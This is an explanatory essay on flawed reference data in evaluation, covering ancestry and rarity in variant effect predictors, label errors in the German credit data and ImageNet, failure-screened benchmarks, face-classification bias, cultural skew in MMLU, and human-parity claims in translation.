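Hoffing, Zeiberg and colleagues (2026), in *Ancestry-specific performance of variant effect predictors in clinical variant classification*, argue that earlier comparisons mixed up ancestry with rarity. Predictors do better on very rare variants, and the European samples contain more of these because far more Europeans have had their DNA sequenced. Predrag Radivojac, a co-author, helped develop MutPred2, one of the three main predictors in the study.

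Suppose a predictor is right on 95% of very rare variants and 80% of the rest, whatever the person's ancestry. If 90% of the European variants and 50% of the African variants in a test are very rare, the predictor will score 93.5% on the European variants and 87.5% on the African ones. The gap would disappear if the test compared variants of similar frequency.

The team found roughly that. When they analyzed all variants together, nearly all 15 comparisons between Europeans and another group showed a significant difference. When they grouped variants by frequency, only five of 42 did. They also applied the predictors to people in the UK Biobank. People of African ancestry had an average of 161 rare missense variants in genes linked to disease, compared with 94 for people of European ancestry. But in every ancestry group, the predictors flagged an average of only 1.6 to 1.8 variants per person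 as strong evidence of disease.

This is good evidence that rarity explains much of the gap between ancestries. It does not rule out errors shared by the predictors and the labels, because the accuracy test still used labels from ClinVar and HGMD. If an African variant was wrongly labelled harmful and a predictor made the same mistake, the test would count the prediction as correct. Frequency estimates are also less reliable for ancestries with few sequenced people, so some variants may be in the wrong frequency group.

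*Genetic background shapes AI-predicted variant effects* (2026) examines another way ancestry could affect predictions. Predictors usually place a variant in one standard sequence, although the person who carries it has other variants too. The study instead used sequences based on the genomes of 3,819 people from around the world and found that a variant's predicted effect can change with the rest of the sequence.

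Developers have started to test for ancestry bias themselves. Orenbuch, Shearer and colleagues (2025), in *Proteome-wide model for human disease genetics*, introduced popEVE, which makes scores comparable across proteins. A predictor may rank the variants within each gene well but still give a mild variant in one gene the same score as a fatal variant in another. popEVE adjusts for this by combining evolutionary data with human population data from the UK Biobank, where more than 90% of participants have European ancestry. The Broad Institute's *New AI model could speed rare disease diagnosis* reports that the model did not perform worse for people from underrepresented backgrounds. Independent tests would make this more convincing, because developers usually find that their new predictor beats all earlier ones, as Livesey and Marsh (2022) point out in *Interpreting protein variant effects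 with computational predictors and deep mutational scanning*.

### Testing against laboratory measurements

The most developed alternative to clinical labels is deep mutational scanning, which measures the effects of thousands of variants of one protein in a single experiment. In one common design, researchers give different variants to cells that need the protein to grow. Cells with a damaging variant multiply more slowly, so that variant becomes rarer in the culture. Other designs measure how much of the protein a cell contains or how well the protein functions. The results do not depend on clinical classifications or on which populations researchers have sequenced.

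Benjamin Livesey and Joseph Marsh at the University of Edinburgh have compared predictors in this way since 2020. Their first comparison, *Using deep mutational scanning to benchmark variant effect predictors* (2020), covered 46 predictors and found that the experiments tended to separate pathogenic from benign variants better than the best predictors did. A larger comparison, *Updated benchmarking of variant effect predictors using deep mutational scanning* (2023), was less favourable to the experiments, finding that some classified variants extremely well but others did so poorly.

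*Variant effect predictor correlation with functional assays* (Livesey and Marsh, 2025), the most recent of these studies, tested 97 predictors on more than 207,000 variants of 36 human proteins. It left out every variant in ClinVar or gnomAD because developers might have trained their predictors on them. For each protein, it compared each predictor's ranking of the variants with the ranking from laboratory assays. It then compared predictors in pairs, using only variants that both had scored, so that no predictor could gain by skipping difficult parts of a protein.

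CPT-1, a model trained without human variant data, ranked first, winning 92.8% of its comparisons on average. AlphaMissense won 90.7%, which was not significantly different. ESCOTT, which uses evolutionary and structural information, ranked third, and popEVE fourth.

Livesey and Marsh then ranked 83 of the predictors on clinical data without removing training variants. SNPred rose from 13th to first and MetaRNN from 18th to second, and both had been trained on clinical labels. Predictors' results in the laboratory and clinical tests had a correlation of 0.98 among models trained without human variants, but 0.84 among models trained on clinical labels. Livesey and Marsh attribute the difference mainly to circularity.

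Models trained on clinical labels might also have learned something about disease that laboratory tests miss. Livesey and Marsh think this is unlikely, partly because VARITY performed about equally well in both tests. Its developers used clinical labels but took great care to avoid circularity. Results from one family of predictors can't settle the question, but they suggest that developers can use clinical labels without gaining an unfair advantage.

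Researchers can also test predictors without clinical labels or experiments by checking whether the predictions match people's traits. *Benchmarking computational variant effect predictors by their ability to infer human traits* (Tabet and colleagues, 2024) did this for 24 predictors in the UK Biobank and in All of Us, where more than half the participants identify as racial or ethnic minorities. AlphaMissense ranked first in both, and the overall rankings were similar. They also largely agreed with the laboratory results.

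Laboratory measurements can also be flawed as reference data, since an experiment may measure something unrelated to the disease. The correlation between the experiment and the best predictor was about 0.8 for some proteins and 0.3 for others, and it is impossible to tell from these figures alone whether the predictor or the experiment was at fault. Where several sets of measurements existed for a protein, Livesey and Marsh chose the one that agreed best with the predictors overall. This protects against a badly flawed experiment, but it also makes the choice of reference data depend on the predictors being tested.

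Circularity could also return as developers start to train on laboratory data. Five of the 97 predictors had already been trained on such data, and Livesey and Marsh excluded the proteins involved when scoring them. Indirect use is harder to exclude. The developers of ESM-1v, a protein language model, chose it from several candidates because it agreed well with laboratory measurements, although they did not train it on them. It did slightly better in the laboratory test than expected from its clinical results.

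A doctor also cannot judge from a good ranking how much weight to give a particular score. Laboratories need a threshold above which a score counts as strong evidence, and researchers usually set it using variants that already have clinical labels. If the predictor was trained on similar labels, its scores can look like stronger evidence than they are. Accuracy also varies so much between genes that a threshold suitable for one may be wrong for another.

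## 1994–2026: label errors in standard machine-learning test sets

Errors in machine-learning test sets have lasted as long as those in the gene databases, and some have also persisted after a correction was published. In one of the oldest cases, researchers used a collection of German loans from the 1970s with a faulty code table for 25 years.

### The German credit data

In 1994, the machine-learning repository of the University of California, Irvine (UCI) released the records of 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany had made between 1973 and 1975. Each record has 20 facts about the borrower and the loan, and whether the borrower repaid as agreed. Researchers use the data to build programs that predict repayment, and often to test whether such programs treat women and men equally. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) counts the dataset among the three most used in research on fair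 algorithms.

The records consist of codes, which a separate table explains. In 2019, the statistician Ulrike Grömping showed that UCI's table contained severe errors. The corrected release, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), is based on another copy of the same data that the University of Munich put online in 2010 and on several other German-language sources.

One error reversed the codes for foreign workers. According to the old table, fewer than 5% of the borrowers were German, which is hard to believe for a regional German bank. The mistake did not change any program's accuracy, because programs use the codes and not their meanings, but it could mislead anyone who tried to explain a prediction or describe the borrowers.

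A more harmful error concerned sex, which the data encode together with marital status. The old table assigned each code to either men or women, but one code covers both single men and women who are married, separated or divorced, so nobody can recover the sex of these borrowers. Studies that relied on the old table counted 310 women and 690 men. The 310 include an unknown number of single men, and any single women were probably counted among the 690 men, because the shared code does not cover them.

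Any finding about women in these data is therefore unreliable. *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019), published some months before the correction, reported that women were 27% more likely than men to have a "bad" credit rating. The counts in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) give the same figure. Of the 310 people labeled as women, 109 defaulted (35.2%), compared with 191 of the 690 labeled as men (27.7%), a ratio of 1.27. But both groups may contain men and women, so the real difference could be larger, smaller or reversed.

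Researchers kept using the data this way after the correction. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) split the combined code into separate columns for sex and marital status, and *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) still sorted the borrowers into men and women. One reason may be that the correction is a separate dataset with a new name, while the UCI Machine Learning Repository still offers the old one. Another, suggested by *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, is that later researchers had an incentive to use the same data as influential early papers.

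### How ImageNet got its labels

The errors in ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, came from the way its builders collected labels. They took the class names from WordNet, a database of English words, and searched the internet for pictures of each class. Then they asked paid online workers whether each picture showed the class. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), about 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part.

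Asking workers a yes-or-no question about each picture made labeling ImageNet feasible, since no worker could keep 1,000 classes in mind. But it also meant that a picture's label was normally the search term that had found it. One such label is enough if each picture shows one main object and each object fits only one class. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues note in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) that many ImageNet pictures show a single clear object, but many others do not.

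Even when an image shows a single object, a worker who sees only one suggested class can accept it when it fits poorly. Beyer and colleagues found a school bus labelled "passenger car" and a feather boa labelled "quill". Workers would probably have chosen the better class if they had seen both. ImageNet also has pairs of classes that nobody can tell apart, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

When a picture shows several objects, a model can lose a point for correctly naming one that isn't the recorded label. It can also learn which label the labelling process tended to record. More than three quarters of the pictures with a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. An ideal program that chose at random among the correct labels would match the recorded one on about 30% of the "desktop computer" pictures. Two leading models matched it on 71%. Some of their score therefore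 came from learning which label was usually recorded, not from recognising objects better.

### Two relabellings and no single error rate

Beyer and colleagues created a new set of labels called ReaL, for "reassessed labels". They used six models to suggest classes for each of the 50,000 validation images. If all six agreed with the original label, the team kept it without review, which settled about half the images. For each of the other 24,889, five online workers judged up to eight suggested classes side by side. The team then combined the workers' answers using a statistical method that accounts for each worker's estimated error rate.

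Because of this shortcut, nobody reviewed a wrong label if all six models reproduced it. The process also left 3,163 images without an accepted label. The original label was acceptable for 90.0% of the other 46,837, so about 4,670 were wrong. If the images without an accepted label also count as errors, the total is about 7,840, or 15.7% of the set. Workers were told to answer "yes" only if they were 95% sure, so they may not have accepted correct labels for some of the 3,163.

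Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 images from scratch and called the result ReImageNet. They trained seven annotators and gave each one groups of related classes. Before labelling any images in a class, the annotators studied them and wrote a working definition of the class. They then drew boxes around the objects that a viewer would notice immediately. Models suggested objects and classes, but the annotators could ignore the suggestions.

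The team had to change its rules repeatedly. It first asked annotators to label every visible object, but the labels then depended on how hard each annotator looked. It also preferred renaming a class to discarding its pictures. The class "ear", for example, means a spike of grain in WordNet, but most of its pictures show corn in various forms. Whether those labels are wrong depends on whether WordNet or the pictures define the class.

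Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, counting the 3.8% of images that show none of the 1,000 classes. Guo's figure of 11.1% comes from the same annotations but excludes the 2% of images the annotators were unsure about. Guo also compared the two relabellings on the remaining 48,912 images.

| | Original label right under ReImageNet | Original label wrong under ReImageNet |
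|---|---|---|
| **Right under ReaL** | 39,054 | 2,402 |
| **Wrong under ReaL** | 4,448 | 3,008 |

The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of these images. Most labels are right under both, so two unrelated sets of judgements with the same error rates would agree on about 77% by chance. The original label is wrong under both relabellings for 3,008 images, compared with about 820 expected by chance. But it is wrong under at least one relabelling for 9,858 images, and under both for only 31% of those.

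About 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong under both relabellings and 20% under at least one. Where the error rate falls between these depends partly on the criteria for a correct label, such as how prominent an object must be and what a class name covers, so better measurement alone would not reveal a single true rate. Even 6% and 20% are not firm limits, because both teams relied on non-experts and used suggestions from models, and could have made the same mistakes. Any error rate given for ImageNet should therefore be accompanied by the criteria used.

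### Confident learning and the audit of ten test sets

Checking every label is expensive, so auditors often use a program to select the labels that people should check. Confident learning, a method by Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang, selects them by comparing each label with a model's predictions. Suppose eight photographs are each labeled "cat" or "dog". The auditor divides them into several parts, trains a model on all parts but one, and uses it to predict the classes of the photographs in the remaining part. The auditor repeats this until every photograph has a prediction from a model that was not trained on it.

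| Photograph | Label | Predicted chance of cat | Predicted chance of dog | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 95% | 5% | cat |
| 2 | cat | 90% | 10% | cat |
| 3 | cat | 85% | 15% | cat |
| 4 | cat | 10% | 90% | dog |
| 5 | dog | 20% | 80% | dog |
| 6 | dog | 40% | 60% | dog |
| 7 | dog | 40% | 60% | dog |
| 8 | dog | 60% | 40% | neither |

Each class then gets a threshold, which is the average predicted chance of that class among the photographs with its label. For "cat" this is (95 + 90 + 85 + 10)/4 = 70%, and for "dog" it is (80 + 60 + 60 + 40)/4 = 60%. A photograph counts as a cat if its predicted chance of "cat" is at least 70%, and as a dog if its predicted chance of "dog" is at least 60%. A photograph that met both thresholds would count as the more likely class.

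Photograph 4 has the label "cat" but counts as a dog, so it is a suspected error. The model also disagrees with the label of photograph 8, but its 60% confidence in "cat" is below the threshold for that class, so the method does not flag it. Separate thresholds help because a model may be more confident about some classes than about others. The method then scales the counts to match the number of labels in each class. Here it estimates that one in four "cat" labels is wrong and that none of the "dog" labels are.

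Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used this method in their 2021 audit of ten test sets of images, text and sound. Online workers reviewed the suspected errors and confirmed 51% of them. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels in a test set were wrong. The share was about 6% for ImageNet and 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches.

These are lower bounds, because the workers reviewed only flagged labels. ReImageNet found about twice as many errors in ImageNet, and ReaL more than two and a half times as many, though each used its own criteria. Confident learning is also poor at finding systematic errors, because models can learn to reproduce them, as happened with the document benchmark RVL-CDIP.

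### Keeping the items that models get wrong

In confident learning, a model's disagreement with a label is a reason to check the label, but benchmark builders often take it as a sign that the item is difficult. When a benchmark is saturated, they may apply a failure screen, which keeps only the items that chosen models get wrong and so risks collecting label errors. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues reviewed the remaining mistakes of leading ImageNet models by hand. Guo reports that roughly half were not genuine mistakes.

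In November 2026, Guo tested 103 classifiers on the ImageNet validation images to measure how strongly failure screens concentrate label errors. Sixty-seven were trained on ImageNet's labels, 22 matched images with text, and 14 were trained on much larger collections and then adapted to ImageNet. Guo used 66 of the first group to study how the error rate changed as screens became stricter, and kept the other two groups to test the result.

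All 66 classifiers got the same 1,892 images wrong. ReImageNet's annotators had reached a decision on 1,833 of these, and 61% had a wrong label (69% under ReaL). Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 204 images (11%) would suit a hard benchmark, because they had a correct label and one kind of object, and none of the 66 models had named anything in them correctly.

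The error rate after a screen follows from a simple count. Suppose there are N images and a share π has wrong labels. If a share c of the wrongly labelled images survives the screen, the survivors include πcN wrong labels. If a share f of all images survives, there are fN survivors. The share of survivors with a wrong label is therefore

θ = πcN/(fN) = πc/f.

The error rate rises whenever wrongly labelled images survive more often than images in general (c > f). Guo's figures are enough to calculate c for a mild screen and a strict one.

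| | ResNet-50 gets the image wrong | All 66 classifiers get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all images that survive (f) | 23.5% | 3.75% |
| Share of wrongly labelled images that survive (c) | 58.7% | 20.7% |
| Share of correctly labelled images that survive | 19.2% | 1.6% |
| Wrong labels among survivors (θ) | 28% | 61% |

For the strict screen, 0.111 × 0.207/0.0375 is about 0.61. The screen removes many wrongly labelled images, but it removes a much larger share of the correctly labelled ones, because a correctly labelled image drops out if any of the 66 models recognises it, while a wrongly labelled one drops out only if a model gives the recorded wrong answer.

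Across the screens in the study, the error rate rose by a factor of about 1.4 each time the number of survivors halved. A curve based on the 66 classifiers was off by an average of 2.4 percentage points when it predicted error rates for screens built from the other two groups. The curve was less accurate on ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 new photographs that other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure. It predicted that 46% of the images that all 66 models missed would have wrong labels, but people who relabelled them found that 67% did. Builders can use the curve as a warning, but they need to check a sample of their own survivors.

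ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of images that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, got wrong in all of 324 zoomed crops. Its builders removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were faulty. Guo matched about half of the benchmark to the original ImageNet images and found that 32% of the matched images had no correct label among the accepted answers. These mislabeled images accounted for about half of the best model's errors on the matched part of the benchmark.

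A screen can still be useful if people check the images it selects. Guo took the 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 for which both relabellings confirmed the original label as the only correct one. The 36 classifiers not used in the screen averaged 22% accuracy before the check and 44% after it, compared with 79% on all validation images. The verified images were still hard, but faulty labels had made the screened set look harder than it was.

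### Why ImageNet-A is an exception

Researchers also used classifier errors to build ImageNet-A. They collected photographs from the web, kept those that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong, and then had people select clear pictures of single objects. The set covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Guo applied a similar screen to the ImageNet validation images from those 200 classes, where 6.5% of the labels are wrong. The screen kept 2.3% of the images. The curve predicted that 60% of these would have wrong labels, but the measured share was 24%. When Guo let the model choose among all 1,000 classes, the screen kept 6.9% of the images, and 28% of those had wrong labels, close to the curve's prediction.

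The restricted choice of answers explains the difference. A model that can choose only among 200 classes cannot confuse an object with any of the other 800, so it gives the recorded label more often. This seems to happen about equally for right and wrong labels, so both c and f fall but their ratio hardly changes (4.3 with 1,000 classes and 3.7 with 200). The screen does not concentrate errors any more than before, although it looks much stricter because fewer images remain.

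People also selected the images in the published ImageNet-A. One annotator checked 200 of them without seeing any model's answers and could decide on 140. Of these, 10% had a wrong label (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%), about the same as in ImageNet as a whole. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the error rate across all 200 would be 37% if all 60 undecided images had wrong labels. *AdVQA*, a set of image questions that had fooled models, provides similar evidence. Its builders removed questions that annotators judged invalid, and Guo found fewer disputed answers in it than in an unscreened set (10.5% against 19.2%).

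### Do label errors change rankings?

A common defence of faulty test sets is that developers mostly want to know which model is better, and label errors seldom change that. Beyer and colleagues provide good evidence for this. They list the scores of 29 single models under the old labels and under ReaL, and apart from one tie, the rankings differ only in two swaps between neighbouring models. ImageNet-V2 seems to support the defence too. Models scored about 12% lower on its new photographs, but its builders concluded that gains on the old test set carried over fully.

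However, ImageNet-V2 is weaker evidence than it looks. New photographs can reveal whether models have adapted too closely to the old ones, but not whether the labelling procedure is faulty if the builders reuse it. According to the human relabelling that Guo used, 11.9% of ImageNet-V2's labels are wrong, about the same share as in the original.

Correcting labels can change the gaps between models' scores even when the ranking stays the same. Among the weaker half of the models that Beyer and colleagues studied, each additional point under the old labels came with about 0.86 points under ReaL, compared with only 0.51 among the stronger half. The best model, Noisy Student, led the next best, BiT-L, by 0.83 points under the old labels but by only 0.01 under ReaL, so the old scores would have overstated the difference for a developer choosing between them.

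Rankings are also less stable when models have learned from different data. Volkov and colleagues compared ten models under the old and new labels. They excluded images with no ImageNet object and accepted any correct label. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, gained 5.1 points, while EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's labels, gained 0.05. EVA-02 still scored higher, but its lead shrank from 18.8 to 13.7 points. EfficientNetV2 fell from third place to fifth, and SigLIP 2 rose from sixth to fourth.

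EVA-02's score barely rose under the new labels because it had often reproduced the old errors. Of the 4,150 images that showed an ImageNet object but had the wrong old label, it classified about 1,400 correctly. It gained a point for each of these under the new labels, yet its total rose by only about 24. It must therefore have lost at least 1,370 points that it had received for matching wrong labels, so it had matched at least a third of them.

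Northcutt and colleagues found that label errors can reverse a ranking of models if they are common enough. With corrected labels, the small model ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet if the prevalence of originally mislabelled images rose by 6%. Selecting images that models get wrong raises that prevalence by far more. When Guo compared the 36 classifiers on the 5,735 screened images and on the 444 verified ones, some moved by as many as eight places. Part of that movement may be chance, since 444 images is a small test, and removing pictures with several objects also changed what the test measured. Correcting the labels in ImageNet-Hard's ImageNet half, while keeping the difficult pictures that contain an ImageNet object, moved each of the top ten of all 103 models by at most two places.

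The defence therefore holds best for large gaps between models with similar training, on test sets that nobody has screened for failures. It does not help in measuring how often a model is right or how it treats a particular group. In the German credit data, the wrong sex code could make every comparison between women and men unreliable without changing the ranking of models by accuracy.

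## 2007–2026: test populations and human baselines that did not represent people in general

A test can mislead even when every label in it is correct. The controls in the heart-gene studies may all have been healthy, but they came from the wrong population, so they could not show that a variant was common elsewhere. AI evaluations have had the same problem because researchers used the faces, questions and volunteers that were easiest to collect, and readers often assumed the scores applied to people in general.

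### Faces from the news

Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), released in 2007, tests whether a program can tell if two photographs show the same person. Its builders took the photographs from Yahoo! news stories whose captions named the people shown. Learned-Miller, Huang and colleagues report in *Labeled Faces in the Wild* that more than 50 papers improved on the best earlier results, and that accuracy on some parts of the test approached 100%.

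The people in those news stories were mostly white men. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) cites an estimate that LFW was 77.5% male and 83.5% white. It also mentions a system that reached 97.35% accuracy on LFW, which its developers did not break down by race or sex. If 83.5% of the test pairs showed white people and the system made no mistakes on them, its accuracy on everyone else could have been as low as 84%. If some group made up only 2% of the pairs, the system could have failed on all of them and still had the same score.

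The builders also used a program to find the faces in the news photographs, so any kind of face it tended to miss was less likely to enter the test. Unlike a failure screen, which concentrates difficult items, this step removed them. The project's website, *Labeled Faces in the Wild Home*, now warns that many groups are not well represented.

A later US government benchmark, IJB-A (2015), was meant to be more diverse, and its builders did not use a face detector. When Buolamwini and Gebru labelled one photograph of each of its 500 people, 79.6% had lighter skin and only 4.4% (22 people) were women with darker skin. In Adience, a 2014 benchmark for recognising age and sex, 86.2% of the people had lighter skin.

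### A test with more balanced groups

Buolamwini and Gebru built their own test from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three European ones (Iceland, Finland and Sweden) because their parliaments had many women and the two groups differ in skin colour. Annotators judged each person's sex from names, titles and photographs, and a dermatologist classified their skin type on a six-point scale. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Women made up 44.6% of the test, and people with darker skin 46.4%.

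In April and May 2017, they used the portraits to test three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. The table gives the error rates.

| Program | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

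The overall rate depends heavily on who is in the test. If Microsoft's program had the same error rate for each group on a test with IJB-A's mix of people, its overall error rate would be

0.044 × 20.8% + 0.160 × 6.0% + 0.202 × 1.7% + 0.594 × 0.0% ≈ 2.2%.

That is about a third of the rate in the table, although the program would be no better for anyone.

To check whether differences in photo quality between the parliaments explained the gaps, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African portraits separately, since these had consistent poses and lighting and showed people of both skin types. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the women with darker skin in these portraits and no one else.

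This does not prove that skin colour itself causes the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) describes a later study of an open-source classifier in which skin type had minimal effect. The cause matters to a developer fixing the program, but the women concerned face the same error rates whatever the cause.

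### The companies' responses and later tests

The three companies received the paper, with their names removed, seven weeks before the results became public. IBM released a new version of its program after 66 days, and Microsoft and Face++ after about 190. Researchers repeated the test in August 2018 and found that the error rates for women with darker skin had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates shrank from 20.8 to 1.5 points for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM.

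IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for women with darker skin on its own copy of the test, but the follow-up audit measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its program was at least 99% confident.

The follow-up also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. They misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of the women with darker skin, respectively, and none of the men with lighter skin. Nobody had measured these two programs earlier, so the comparison can't prove that naming the other three companies made them improve, but the timing makes it likely. Those three may also have adapted their programs to this particular test. The auditors had not shared the images, but the paper contained enough information to rebuild the set.

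Outsiders can no longer test new programs on the original images. The Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* explains that European privacy law now protects many of the photographs, so the organisation has released the programs' original outputs instead.

Police and border agencies use these systems to recognise people, which is a different task from classifying a face as male or female. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 recognition programs on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from government databases rather than the web. False matches, in which a program mistakes two different people for one, were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the program.

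Accuracy has since improved greatly, but large differences in false matches between populations remain. In NIST's tests of March 2025, the ten best systems produced on average about 23 times as many false matches for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Poor photographs probably do not explain the difference, because these comparisons use high-quality portraits, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. *FRTE Demographics* lists under-representation in the training data as one possible cause.

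The true ratio may be smaller, because cameras and lighting differ between countries and the rate of label errors may too. If an agency has filed two visa photographs of one person under different names, a program's correct match between them is counted as a false match. The chief scientist of a face recognition company told the Federation that the ratio between racial groups in practice is about 1.5.

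Newer face datasets still contain few people with dark skin. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) applied a skin-tone classifier to several widely used datasets and found that none had a significant share of the five darkest tones on a ten-tone scale. Those datasets included FACET and FairFace, which were designed for testing fairness. The classifier's errors could affect these counts.

### What 27 faces can show

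Breaking results down by group makes each estimate less certain. The South African portraits included only about 27 women with lighter skin, and none of the three programs made a mistake on them. If a program's true error rate for such women is p, the chance of it making no errors on 27 faces is (1 − p)²⁷. That chance is 5% when p is 10.5%, so a perfect result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10%.

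The South African set also had about 154 women with darker skin, for whom Microsoft's error rate was 23.8%. The standard error is

√(0.238 × 0.762/154) ≈ 3.4 percentage points,

which gives a 95% range of roughly 17% to 31%. Sampling error therefore cannot explain the gap between the two groups. But if someone divided the 27 women into three age groups of nine, a perfect result in one of them would be compatible with an error rate of up to 28%.

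Dividing results into very small groups requires care because, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, a ratio of two noisy estimates is even noisier. In its most extreme example, a system made 358 times as many false matches for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, and the exact figure deserves little trust. Still, merging a small group into the average only hides the uncertainty. A developer who had broken down results on IJB-A would have had 22 women with darker skin in the sample and would have needed to find more.

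### Exam questions about the United States

Language tests can also represent some populations much better than others. MMLU is a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, compiled from English-language sources. Developers often translate it to test models in other languages. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 annotators examine 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in all. At least three people judged each question, and for 28% of the questions a majority said that answering required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect.

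Most of that knowledge was Western. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the culture tags, South Asian culture for 4% and African culture for 1.1%. Among the questions about Western culture, 73.9% required knowledge of the United States. The 28% figure comes from a sample with equal numbers of questions from every subject, so the share in the full benchmark could differ. The share also varies by subject, from 68% in the humanities to about 3% in science, technology and mathematics.

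A question about US history has the same correct answer in Swahili as in English, so including it is not a label error, and the benchmark is a reasonable test of that knowledge. The mistake is to treat the score on a Swahili translation as a measure of how well a model serves people in Kenya or Tanzania, who may need to ask about their own law and history.

Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models separately on the 792 culturally sensitive questions and on the other 2,058. Compared with the ranking on the whole sample, the sensitive questions produced an average of 5.7 changes of rank per language, and the others produced 3.4. Singh and colleagues conclude that cultural knowledge has a significant effect on rankings.

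Part of that difference would probably appear even if culture had no effect. The sensitive set is smaller, so its scores are noisier. For a model that gets 70% right, the standard error is 1.6 points on 792 questions and 1.0 on 2,058. The other questions also make up 72% of the whole sample, so the ranking on them is bound to resemble the overall one. The subjects differ too, since the humanities account for 56% of the sensitive questions but only 10% of the others. Some models may rise on the sensitive questions because they are better at philosophy, not because they know more about the West. Ranking the models on random sets of 792 questions with the same mix of subjects as the sensitive set would show how much of the change in rank comes from culture.

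### Human parity in translation

Human judgements of a system's work depend on who the judges are and what they see. In March 2018, Hassan, Aue and colleagues reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that a Microsoft system had reached "human parity", meaning that people's scores for its translations and for professionals' translations showed no statistically significant difference. Bilingual online workers saw one sentence at a time and rated the accuracy of its translation from 0 to 100. The team limited its claim to the test set it had used and did not claim that the system made no errors.

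A definition like this needs a large and sensitive test, because finding no difference is weak evidence of equality when the test could easily have missed a difference. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk repeated the comparison in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), asking professional translators to choose between the human and machine versions of isolated sentences and whole articles. The table shows how often they preferred the human version, excluding ties.

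| What the translators judged | Single sentences | Whole articles |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86 of 189 (46%) | 104 of 178 (58%) |
| Quality of the English | 106 of 172 (62%) | 99 of 143 (69%) |

When rating accuracy one sentence at a time, even professionals showed no significant preference between the human and machine translations, but they preferred the human versions of whole articles. The machine translation system translated each sentence without seeing the others. In one six-sentence article it gave an app three different names, including "Twitter Move Car", while the human translator always called it "WeChat Move the Car". A rater who sees one sentence at a time cannot notice this inconsistency.

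Results also depended on the raters' expertise. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), professional translators preferred the human translations to the machine translations, but non-experts did not.

Another problem was that some of the Chinese source texts were themselves translations from English, because the translation contest that supplied the test set used the same articles in both directions. For these texts, the "human translation" was the original English article. Läubli and colleagues used only articles first written in Chinese. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) also analysed those articles separately and concluded that the system had not reached parity on them.

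Human reference translations can be poor too. Hassan and colleagues found some of "remarkably poor quality", and observed that online workers hired to translate often used machine translation themselves. A system that resembles such a reference may only resemble another machine. (The dispute concerns a system from 2018, and settles nothing about the much stronger ones that followed.)

### Agreement within a narrow group

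Benchmark builders often have several annotators label each item and treat agreement as a sign that the label is right. This catches random errors but not errors that most of the annotators share.

Suppose annotators have to mark insulting messages, and one message contains a phrase that is friendly in a dialect few of them speak. If 80% of the people in the pool would take it as an insult, a majority of three annotators will mark it wrongly with probability

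0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 0.90.

With eleven annotators, the probability of a wrong label rises to about 99%. Hiring more people from the same pool makes the wrong label more likely, and a reviewer who looks only at agreement will trust it more. One speaker of the dialect would be more useful than the eight extra annotators, but a majority vote would discard that person's answer.

Judgements can be useful even when the people making them disagree. The professionals in the study by Läubli and colleagues agreed with one another only weakly (a kappa of 0.13 to 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but their judgements together still revealed a difference that the earlier test had missed.

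### What a human baseline measures

When developers say that a system is "above human level", they usually mean that it scored higher than the average of some group of people who took the same test. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argued that the language benchmarks of the time could not show whether systems or people were better. Systems have improved greatly since then, but comparing them with humans still requires a suitable group of people.

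Many benchmark reports give no human baseline or few details about how it was measured. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 101 reports on benchmarks of questions about images. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit, and only one stated the screen resolution.

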